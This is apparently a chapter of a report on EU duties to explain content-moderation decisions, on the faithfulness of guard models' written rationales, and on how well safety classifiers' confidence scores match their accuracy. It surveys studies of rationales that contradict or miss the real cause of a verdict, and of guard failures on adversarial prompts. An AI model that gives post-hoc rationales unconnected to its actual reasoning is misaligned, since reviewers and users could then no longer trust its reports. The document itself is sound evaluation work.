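European Union law contains the most detailed duties to explain moderation decisions. Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires hosting services to send a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Restrictions include removals, demotions and suspensions. A flag that a reviewer dismisses before anything happens to the post creates no such duty, so giving reasons for every flag would go further than the law requires.

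The statement must set out the facts the service relied on and the user's routes of redress. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it must also name the legal or contractual ground and explain why the content falls under it. These requirements concern the decision's justification. As for its cause, the platform must disclose only any use of automated means to detect the content or take the decision, so it can comply without mentioning any feature of its classifier.

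Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of these complaints, which can't be resolved by automation alone, though the original removal can still be fully automatic. The article covers only services that spread users' content to the public, so a person banned from a private chat service may not be able to rely on it.

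Article 15, the only one of the three that concerns accuracy, requires a public report at least once a year with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Very large platforms must break the indicators down by official EU language, while small companies are mostly exempt from Articles 15 and 20. The indicators cover whole systems, so the platform with 1,000 removals would report an error rate of about 7%. That is of little use to a user whose post scored 0.55 and who had a 45% chance of being wrongly treated.

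### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring disclosure of the cause. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises Article 22 as a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. Where such decisions are allowed, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A ban that costs a trader their income is much more likely to qualify as significant than the removal of one comment.

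Article 22 can still apply when a human reviews the flag. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a flag that reviewers almost always confirm might also be a decision, although that case was about credit and involved two separate companies.

The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), usually known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, and handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal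 data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the sentence that matters most here. The person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". "Actually" rules out a good reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A rationale that a language model composes afterwards could satisfy Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, if it cites the right rule and the right words, and still fall short of this standard.

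### The AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers areas such as employment, credit and policing, but not content moderation. The right might therefore cover a classifier that an employer runs on staff messages to monitor behaviour, but it wouldn't cover the same classifier run on public posts.

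The date when Article 86 starts to apply is disputable. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, has since postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposed postponement as covering Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the final law kept that scope, the right already applies. But the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027 because none are classified as high-risk before then.

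### Disclosure of confidence

None of these provisions expressly requires a company to disclose its confidence in an individual decision. The Digital Services Act requires error rates only for whole systems. Under the GDPR, a person could argue that comparing a score with a threshold is part of the procedure actually applied, or that a score attached to their account is personal data they can request a copy of. Both arguments seem reasonable, but even if one succeeded, someone whose harmless post on the gaming forum was flagged would learn only that the classifier had been confident.

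### Rationales that a model can always write

A guard model can write a rationale for any verdict, however doubtful. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. Each model reads a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and returns a verdict. In OpenAI's hardest test, the larger model matched the reference labels for several policies at once on 46.3% of items. It can write equally complete reasoning for the items it gets wrong.

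OpenAI's documents differ on how far to trust that reasoning. The release announcement says developers can review it to understand how the model reaches its decisions, and the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says the model can "tell you why it made the decision it made". OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. A reviewer could therefore read a persuasive argument based on a rule the platform doesn't have. The download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, says the raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners, not general users.

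For a shorter rationale, the guide recommends asking the model to decide and then justify its decision briefly. The sample output gives the verdict first, then rule numbers, the word "high" for confidence, and one sentence of justification. Because that sentence is written after the verdict, it can't have influenced it, though it may summarise the longer reasoning that came before. The confidence label is also text the model generates, and the guide gives no figures on how often verdicts labelled "high" are right.

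Training is another reason to be cautious about a model's explanations. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, point out that developers often create training examples by giving a larger model the prompt and the correct label and asking it to justify that label. The guard model then learns from arguments whose conclusion was fixed in advance. OpenAI instead rewarded its internal version for matching experts' correct judgments. It put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of the public models. This avoids teaching them to write reasoning that merely looks good, but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful.

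### Rationales that contradict the verdict

Some failures are visible in the explanation itself. *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxicity detection, reproduces an explanation whose reasoning is that a post demeans gay people and meets the definition of hate speech, but whose conclusion is that the post is therefore "Normal".

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examines guard models whose rationales contradict their verdicts. A rationale may identify a harmful request while the verdict is "safe", or describe a harmless one while the verdict is "unsafe". Both errors appeared in a guard model with ordinary fine-tuning. Evaluators also scored whether each rationale applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. Verdicts were less accurate in groups of items with lower scores, so a contradiction is a useful warning, and a reviewer can spot it without a confidence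 score.

The absence of a contradiction is weaker evidence. A model that the researchers trained on preferences between outputs had a higher average consistency score on prompts than their own method (9.65 against 9.36), but a lower detection score (80.7 against 81.6 on F1, which combines missed violations and false alarms). The most consistent rationales therefore didn't come with the most accurate verdicts, though both methods did far better than the untrained model on both measures. A platform that trains its model to avoid contradictions may lose some of the warnings they provided.

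### Rationales that miss the cause

A model's rationale can fully support its verdict and still have nothing to do with how the model reached it. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT models why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic. For "Can you read?", the explanation was that the author probably meant to belittle another person's intelligence. Most explanations followed a similar template. The models are now old, and the prompt asked why the comment "is toxic", which practically required them to defend the mistake. But a review tool that asks for the reason for a flag also assumes that the flag is correct.

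To look for causes another way, the researchers had each model describe an imagined author and situation for each comment, then compared the scenes for wrongly flagged comments with those for correctly passed ones. Debate, conspiracy and politics were more prominent in the scenes for wrong flags. Adding a topic cue before a comment also changed how often models flagged it. This result is better evidence of a cause than anything the models wrote about their own verdicts, and the template explanations didn't mention the effect.

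It is harder to establish how often rationales are unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model explains itself by the same process that produces its answers, without access to information about that process, so real introspection is unlikely. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable, because language models react to small changes in wording and asking for an explanation can change the answer. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that tests of free-form explanations may measure only whether a model's outputs agree with each other. If these arguments are right, there is no good evidence for a platform's claim that its rationales are faithful, or for a critic's estimate of how many are not.

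Islam and colleagues propose a guard model, ARBITER, whose explanations are easier to test. It writes the best case for a prompt being safe and the best case for it being unsafe, compares them, and gives a verdict with the phrases that made the prompt unsafe. An engineer can remove those phrases and see whether the verdict changes. Islam and colleagues report that the model relies on the phrases it cites. The version trained on the WildGuardMix dataset matched the annotated phrases with an F1 of 78 on that dataset and 68 on ToxicChat, which it hadn't seen, so its citations were less accurate on unfamiliar content.

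For "kill presentation", the cited phrase would presumably be "kill". That faithfully explains what caused the flag but doesn't give the user a justification, since the platform has no rule against the word.

### How rationales read when the verdict is wrong

Liartis and colleagues built a system that detects and explains hate speech in English, French and Greek, and had people rate its explanations. Its explanations for misclassified texts scored lower on content but were still acceptably fluent. Users and reviewers are therefore more likely to catch an error by checking the explanation's claims against the post than by judging how well it is written.

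*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) offers some evidence that the content of an explanation can reveal errors. It compares the words language models mention in their explanations with those a simple, transparent classifier uses. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more words that pointed to a different label. This may be partly because a text that a model gets wrong probably contains more evidence against the model's answer, and any explanation that quotes the text will include some of it. Even so, a reviewer could treat an explanation with a lot of counter-evidence as a reason to check the flag again.

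These results suggest that a close reader can often detect a bad rationale, but that its style offers little help in doing so. Neither result measures how certain the explanations sound.

### A statement that admits the doubt

The obvious objection to giving reasons for every flag is that a fluent reason makes a doubtful flag look well founded. It has some experimental support, since in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) explanations raised people's reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones. But the platform chooses what goes into the statement, and it can include the doubt. If it hides "kill presentation" until someone has reviewed it, it could write:

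> We have hidden your post "kill presentation" until a person reviews it. An automated system flagged it under our rule against threats of violence because it contains the word "kill". The system did not have the rest of the conversation. When we last checked flags with similar scores, about half were wrong. We have not decided that your post breaks the rule. If you were talking about a piece of work, you can tell us or link to the earlier messages. You can also make a formal complaint within six months, or go to an independent dispute body or court.

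The statement gives the cause and the rule separately, with no made-up connection between them. The user also learns which missing fact would decide the case. If the thread is about slides, the reviewer restores the post. If "Presentation" is the nickname of a colleague the user has been threatening, the reviewer sends a new statement that quotes the thread, and the user then has a real justification to contest.

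The sentence about similar flags needs labelled data. A platform without any should write "We have not measured how often flags like this one are right", which is less helpful but true. The platform should not convert the raw score into words. On the gaming forum, a score of 0.88 would have become "very likely a threat", though most posts with that score were harmless.

Article 17 requires the platform to explain why it considers the content to be against its terms, and a platform that hasn't decided whether it is can't honestly do so. The cleaner solution is to add a term that lets the platform briefly hide a possible threat pending review, and to cite that term as the ground in the statement. To remove the post permanently, the platform needs a reviewer who can write the justification.

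Naming the word "kill" in a notice will teach some abusive users to write "k1ll", but they can also discover this by reposting. A more likely problem is that the admission that the classifier may be wrong becomes boilerplate. If every notice ends with "automated systems can make mistakes", whoever wrote "kill presentation" gets the same warning as someone who made an explicit threat, and learns nothing from it about their own case.

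## How closely safety classifiers' confidence matches their accuracy

Someone must label similar flags and count the mistakes before a platform can tell the person who wrote "kill presentation" that about half of those flags were wrong. A tool that withholds explanations, adds margins of error or explains the doubt also needs some estimate of how uncertain the flag is. Since 2024, researchers have compared the confidence scores of about thirty models with the models' accuracy. The scores are usually too high, and how far off they are depends heavily on the content.

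### Where the score comes from

The toy classifier calculates a probability directly, but a guard model writes text, so the software around it has to derive a score. It gives the model the item and an instruction, then looks at the next token (a word or part of a word) that the model is about to write. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, $z$. The software takes the logits of the two possible verdicts and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

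$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The score is the probability the model gave to "unsafe" divided by the total it gave to "unsafe" and "safe". This step, called renormalisation, leaves out the probability given to other tokens. If "unsafe" had 0.54, "safe" 0.06 and everything else 0.40, the score is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. Some guards use "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful" as the verdicts instead. The confidence in the decision is the larger of the two renormalised probabilities, so it is never below 0.5.

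Using the probability of the verdict token as a confidence score works poorly for some guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, probably because the reasoning has already determined that token. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one such guard and found that 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. A platform that wants to remove posts scoring above 0.95 and review those between 0.6 and 0.95 would have almost nothing to review.

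The software can also prompt the model for a confidence rating, for example from 1 to 10. This doesn't require access to logits, but it allows only a few values, and the model generates the rating as text, like the rest of its answer.

Vendors of moderation services often return a score without explaining how they calculate it. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) left such services out of its tests because the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". A score of 0.8 may mean only that the item looks worse than one scored 0.7.

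### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ decisions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of decisions that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a guard makes 200 decisions, and we use two bins. The upper bin holds 120 decisions with an average confidence of 0.97, of which 102 (85%) were right. The lower bin holds 80 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 52 (65%) were right. Then

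$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{120}{200}\,|0.85 - 0.97| + \tfrac{80}{200}\,|0.65 - 0.70| = 0.072 + 0.020 = 0.092$$

On average, the confidence is off by about 9 percentage points. This average doesn't show whether the confidence is too high or too low, since the lower bin would add the same 0.020 if 75% of its decisions had been right. Small samples also inflate the average. In a bin of five decisions with a confidence of 0.9, the accuracy can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, so even a calibrated guard shows a gap of at least 0.1.

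Overconfidence alone can't raise the expected calibration error (ECE) above the error rate. Confidence can't exceed 1, so in an overconfident bin the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the bin's error rate. If the ECE is higher than the overall error rate, some of it must come from correct decisions with too little confidence.

### The 2024 audit of guard models

The first broad audit appears to be by Liu and colleagues, who tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. Some guards classify users' prompts, some the chat model's responses, and some both. On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard the highest, 28.5%. On responses, the averages ran from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0%. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor. A single guard's ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4%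 on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

The study concludes that guard models tend to be overconfident. Most of the scores from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were between 0.9 and 1, far more than their accuracy justified. But two of the seven ordinary prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, so every flag in them is correct. A flag with a confidence of 0.7 then counts as underconfident, even if the guard is perfectly calibrated on mixed content. Llama Guard 3 missed only 1.0% of the prompts in one of these datasets, SimpleSafetyTests, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 7.6%, so most of that gap must come from correct flags.

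The same reasoning changes how we should read the result for adversarial prompts, which attackers have disguised to get past safety measures. WildGuard classified these well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. If $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts it caught, $E$ the number of wrong decisions and $N$ the total, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{E}{N} \le \frac{E}{TP + E} = \frac{2(1 - F_1)}{2 - F_1} \approx 0.134$$

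At most 13.4% of the decisions were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points. Unless the published figures rest on different definitions, at least 21 points come from correct decisions made with too little confidence. This underconfidence is still a serious fault, because a platform that blocked prompts only above 0.95 confidence could let through many attacks that WildGuard had classified correctly.

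All six guards that classify prompts were poorly calibrated on the adversarial set, with ECEs from 34.9% to 69.3%. On the responses to those prompts, the nine guards had ECEs from 12.1% to 30.8%. The researchers suggest this is because attacks change the wording of prompts more than that of responses. Calibration also varied with the chat model that wrote the response. One guard's ECE was 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on responses from Solar, but these subsets have only 62 and 45 items, so chance may account for part of the difference.

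To see what drives the scores, Liu and colleagues prompted the guards with only a single space, and then with only the word "unsafe". The table shows the probability of "safe" in percent.

| Guard | A space | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 |
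| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 |

The word lowered the probability of "safe" for every guard, but it changed the verdict for only two, Llama Guard and Aegis Permissive. Aegis Defensive already classified the blank prompt as unsafe. Neither input contains a request, so the shifts show that a single word can change the score regardless of context, much as "kill" does in the toy classifier.

In another test, three versions of Llama Guard classified chat model responses that had been replaced with a space. For Llama Guard 3, the average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones. A blank response can't be harmful, so the score for a response partly reflects the prompt. If a chat model's refusal gets a high harm score, that score may reflect the user's request rather than the refusal.

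### General-purpose models as moderators

Many platforms use general-purpose language models to moderate content. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six of them and four guard models on about 200 items from each of seven existing datasets, roughly half harmful and half benign. The datasets include abusive dialogue, implied hate, disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each general-purpose model had to answer A to flag an item or B not to, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also calculated a separate confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to A and B.

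The six models are open, have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results don't show how well the largest current models are calibrated. The first ECE column in the table and the two columns that split the items by true label use the letter probabilities.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
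| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.088 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.403 | 0.102 | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 0.189 |

Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision. Among the other five models, ECE ranged from 0.127 to 0.368. Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones, the most of the five. OLMo also had the lowest ECE, so a platform that chose its moderator by ECE alone would have picked it.

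The stated confidence was better calibrated than the letter probabilities for every model, though Hu found it worse at ranking errors. This is encouraging for platforms that use closed models, but a ten-value scale can't distinguish a flag that is 96% likely to be right from one that is 99% likely.

The guards were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models. Their ECEs ranged from 0.076 for Aegis to 0.178 for ShieldGemma, while the general-purpose models averaged 0.205. Part of that advantage may come from WildGuard and Aegis having trained on data that overlaps with two of the datasets. Without the overlapping cases, the guards' average ECE was 0.13. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, and many of those it missed involved kinds of harm that its policy doesn't cover.

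A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version, and far fewer false alarms. So writing out reasoning doesn't always make confidence scores unreliable, even though one guard's scores were almost all 0 or 1 when it did so.

Hu also swapped the letters, so that (B) meant "flag", for four models on three of the datasets. In four of the twelve cases, the main type of error reversed. On a dataset of moral judgements, OLMo had missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. The software reads the confidence from the same letters, so a post's score can depend on which letter stands for a flag.

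### How a good average can hide bad flags

Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence and was right about the harmful items but wrong about the benign ones. Its overall ECE of 0.368 is far from both figures. OLMo's overall ECE is lower than the average of its two group figures, because its overconfidence on harmful items and underconfidence on benign ones partly cancel when both groups fall in the same confidence bins.

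The contrast between 0.030 and 0.730 exaggerates the calibration problem, because splitting items by their true label produces a gap between confidence and accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose such a classifier flags 100 posts with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them are harmful. The gap is 0.2 for the harmful posts, where every flag is right, and 0.8 for the 20 harmless posts, where every flag is wrong.

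A reviewer sees only flags and doesn't know the true labels, so the useful figure is the calibration of flags alone. Hu's error rates imply that about 52% of Llama's flags were right. Half of all the items were harmful, so a flagged item was only slightly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

An overall ECE can be low while the scores on flags are badly wrong, because a typical platform passes far more posts than it flags. Suppose a classifier passes 900 posts with a confidence of 0.98 and is right about 98% of them. It flags another 100 with a confidence of 0.85, but only 45 of these flags are right. The ECE is

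$$0.9 \times |0.98 - 0.98| + 0.1 \times |0.45 - 0.85| = 0.04$$

An ECE of 4% looks excellent, but every score that a reviewer sees is 40 points too high.

Even an ECE calculated only on flags can hide poor calibration for one group of users. The toy classifier gives "kill you" a score of 0.88. If 100 of these flags come from the gaming forum, where 40 are right, and 900 come from elsewhere, where 840 are right, then 88% of all the flags are right. The measured error is zero, even though the score overstates accuracy on the gaming posts by 48 percentage points. A platform can find this only if it measures calibration separately by forum, language or group of users, with enough labels in each.

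Conversely, a poor ECE can come mainly from items that the guard passed. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in one set and wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Its ECE on that set was 28.6%, but most of its mistakes were harmful prompts it had passed, which a reviewer of flags would not see.

### Newer guards and closed systems

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard and compares it with twelve existing guards on seven datasets not used to train it. The table gives ECE in percent for seven of the thirteen guards. PHTest consists of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

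| Guard | Average of seven datasets | XSTest responses | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8 | 1.9 | 15.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| WildGuard | 10.9 | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 23.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 3.3 | 65.4 |

Newer guards were not consistently better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 had a higher average ECE than Llama Guard 3 and did much worse on negative log-likelihood (1.69 against 0.47), which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the best at separating harmful items from harmless ones, but their confidence scores on PHTest were far off. When a flag is a false alarm of this kind, a reviewer needs to know that it is doubtful.

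LLaDA-Guard works differently from the others. Most guards predict one verdict token from the text. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\bigl(\log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})\bigr)$$

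where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Every hidden word contributes, so a single alarming word should have less influence. In one test, Lek and colleagues attached the same harmless response to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. The average probability of "unsafe" rose by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard and by 0.10 for LLaDA-Guard. This supports the design, but the calibration results support it less strongly. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE was less than one point below that of Llama Guard 3, and its developers ran the comparison.

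Developers report even lower figures for other recent guards. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a guard that gives a label without reasoning had an ECE of 4.3%. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of what a chat model might go on to write, and reports an ECE of 2.5% on one dataset, against 9.8% for a version of Qwen3Guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training intended to make guards respond to meaning rather than wording. This training lowered the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on a dataset of chat responses, but the larger Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of at least 23% afterwards. These results show that good calibration is possible on some data, but they all come from the methods' own developers.

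We also can't rank guards by combining figures from different papers. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 15.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.3% for the same model and dataset. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Lek and colleagues report 28.8% and *UNIGUARD* reports 4.5%. Lek and colleagues ran the model in its "strict" mode, which may explain part of the difference.

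Much less is known about closed systems. Hu could not calculate a token-based ECE for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini because its API does not return the probabilities, though the older GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 0.146. Pham and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these audits covers the classifiers that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own services. A platform that buys moderation from a vendor therefore can't look up the classifier's calibration and has to measure it on labelled content.

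### Methods of recalibration

A platform can correct a classifier's scores without retraining the classifier. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two logits. A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With $T = 4$, the toy classifier's score for "kill you" falls from 0.88 to 0.62. The platform needs labelled items, and chooses the $T$ that makes the observed labels most probable.

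Hu fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the benchmark and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.035, and Llama's from 0.368 to 0.118. Both halves contained the same mixture of datasets, so the result doesn't show that a fitted temperature works on content from other datasets.

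Temperature scaling also can't move a score across 0.5. On the gaming forum, only 40% of the posts scored 0.88 were threats. Their score stays above 0.5 however high the platform sets $T$, so the tool will still present each flag as more likely right than wrong. The platform needs a correction that can also shift scores up or down. To fit one, it has to collect labels from the forum and accept that some decisions will change.

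Contextual calibration and batch calibration need no labels. Both divide the probability of each verdict by an estimate $b$ of the guard's general preference for that verdict, and then rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat p(y) \propto \frac{p(y)}{b(y)}$$

Contextual calibration takes $b$ from the guard's output for a blank input, such as a space. It requires access to the guard's instruction and probabilities. Batch calibration takes $b$ from the average output over a batch of unlabelled items from the platform.

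The table shows some of the large gains and losses that Liu and colleagues found. They fitted the temperatures on a different dataset, XSTest, because a platform often has no labels for its own content. ECE is in percent.

| Guard and dataset | Harmful items | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 25.2 |
| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 33.8 | 32.4 | 58.7 | 33.6 |
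| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix prompts | 44% | 20.5 | 20.4 | 15.0 | 18.1 |
| Aegis Permissive, ToxicChat | 13% | 8.2 | 14.9 | 9.2 | 27.9 |
| MD-Judge, WildGuardMix responses | 17% | 7.7 | 13.0 | 33.7 | 22.9 |

The formula explains the extreme results for WildGuard. It gives a blank prompt a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so contextual calibration divides every "unsafe" probability by 0.005. A prompt with a 2% probability of being unsafe ends up at 80%:

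$$\hat p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{0.02/0.005}{0.02/0.005 + 0.98/0.995} \approx 0.80$$

Flagging every prompt with high confidence brings the expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero on a set of only harmful prompts, but it produces many confident false alarms on a set that also includes harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues describe contextual calibration as impressively effective for prompts, since it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards. The largest improvement was 2.9 points, for Llama Guard 2, from 22.9% to 20.0%. Without the two datasets that contain no harmless prompts, Llama Guard 2's average instead rises from 20.7% to 22.0%, and Llama Guard 3's rises from 19.2% to 19.9%. Of the three Llama Guard versions, only the original still improves. Contextual calibration relies on a blank input, which is a poor substitute for a real exchange between a user and a chat model, and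 on responses it made seven of the nine guards worse.

Batch calibration fails when one class is much more common than the other, because it treats the guard's average output as a bias to remove. Suppose a guard's average probability of "unsafe" is 0.05 because only one post in twenty breaks the rules. Batch calibration then raises a post's probability from 0.10 to 0.68, and the post is flagged. On prompts, the method raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) of all six guards. Most content on most platforms is harmless, so the method is a bad choice for them unless they can assemble a balanced batch, which requires labels.

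Temperature scaling was the safest of the three methods. It lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, even with temperatures fitted on another dataset. The exception was MD-Judge, the best calibrated to begin with, whose average rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. If a guard isn't overconfident, a temperature fitted on unsuitable data can make it underconfident or overconfident.

### Calibration on new content

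A calibrated score can become wrong on another platform simply because fewer posts there break the rules. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark in which half of the items are harmful. On a platform where the share is $\pi$, and harmful and harmless posts otherwise look the same as in the benchmark, the correct odds for a score $s$ are

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 5% of items are harmful, a score of 0.9 gives odds of $9 \times 0.053 = 0.47$, or a probability of 0.32, so about two out of three flags with that score are wrong. WildGuard is a good guard, but with the error rates Hu measured, 87% of its flags would be right if half of all items were harmful, and 26% if only 5% were. LLaDA-Guard's formula also assumes equal shares of harmful and harmless items, so it would need the same correction.

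A platform can make this correction if it knows only how common violations are, but that isn't enough to correct for changes in the content itself. Pham and colleagues measured ECEs between 2.1% and 9.3% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on ordinary prompts and responses. Its ECE rose to between 39.5% and 49.2% on logs of AI agents using tools and on cases where it had to apply a policy it was given. All six public guards they tested exceeded 30% on at least one of three such benchmarks. One guard built to find policy violations had an ECE of 15.2% on a policy-violation benchmark and 45.0% on the ag

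 logs.

The researchers' own guard, UniGuard, starts from the same small Qwen3Guard. They took 1,000 cases and made versions of each as a prompt, a conversation or a log of one or more agents, with the original response where there was one. During training, the software compares the guard's confidence in one version with the probability it gives the correct label in another version of the same case. If the confidence is 0.95 and the other probability is 0.70, the guard gets a penalty for overconfidence. The penalty for an equal amount of underconfidence is half as large, because people can review a hesitant decision but may never see a confident mistake.

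UniGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) on the three new benchmarks was between 5.9% and 10.0%. Without the penalty, it was between 25.4% and 38.1%, with nearly the same F1, so the penalty improved the confidence scores rather than the decisions. Temperature scaling on the researchers' own data left an average ECE of 18.5%, more than twice UniGuard's 7.9%.

The penalty also made a confidence threshold work more consistently on new benchmarks. The researchers chose a threshold at which the guard could handle at least 80% of their development cases automatically. On the new benchmarks, the version without the penalty exceeded that threshold in only 34% to 42% of cases, compared with 73% to 78% for UniGuard. A platform using the version without the penalty would have sent reviewers about three times as many cases as planned. The training cases are synthetic, though, and the researchers don't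 claim that the result extends to new kinds of harm.

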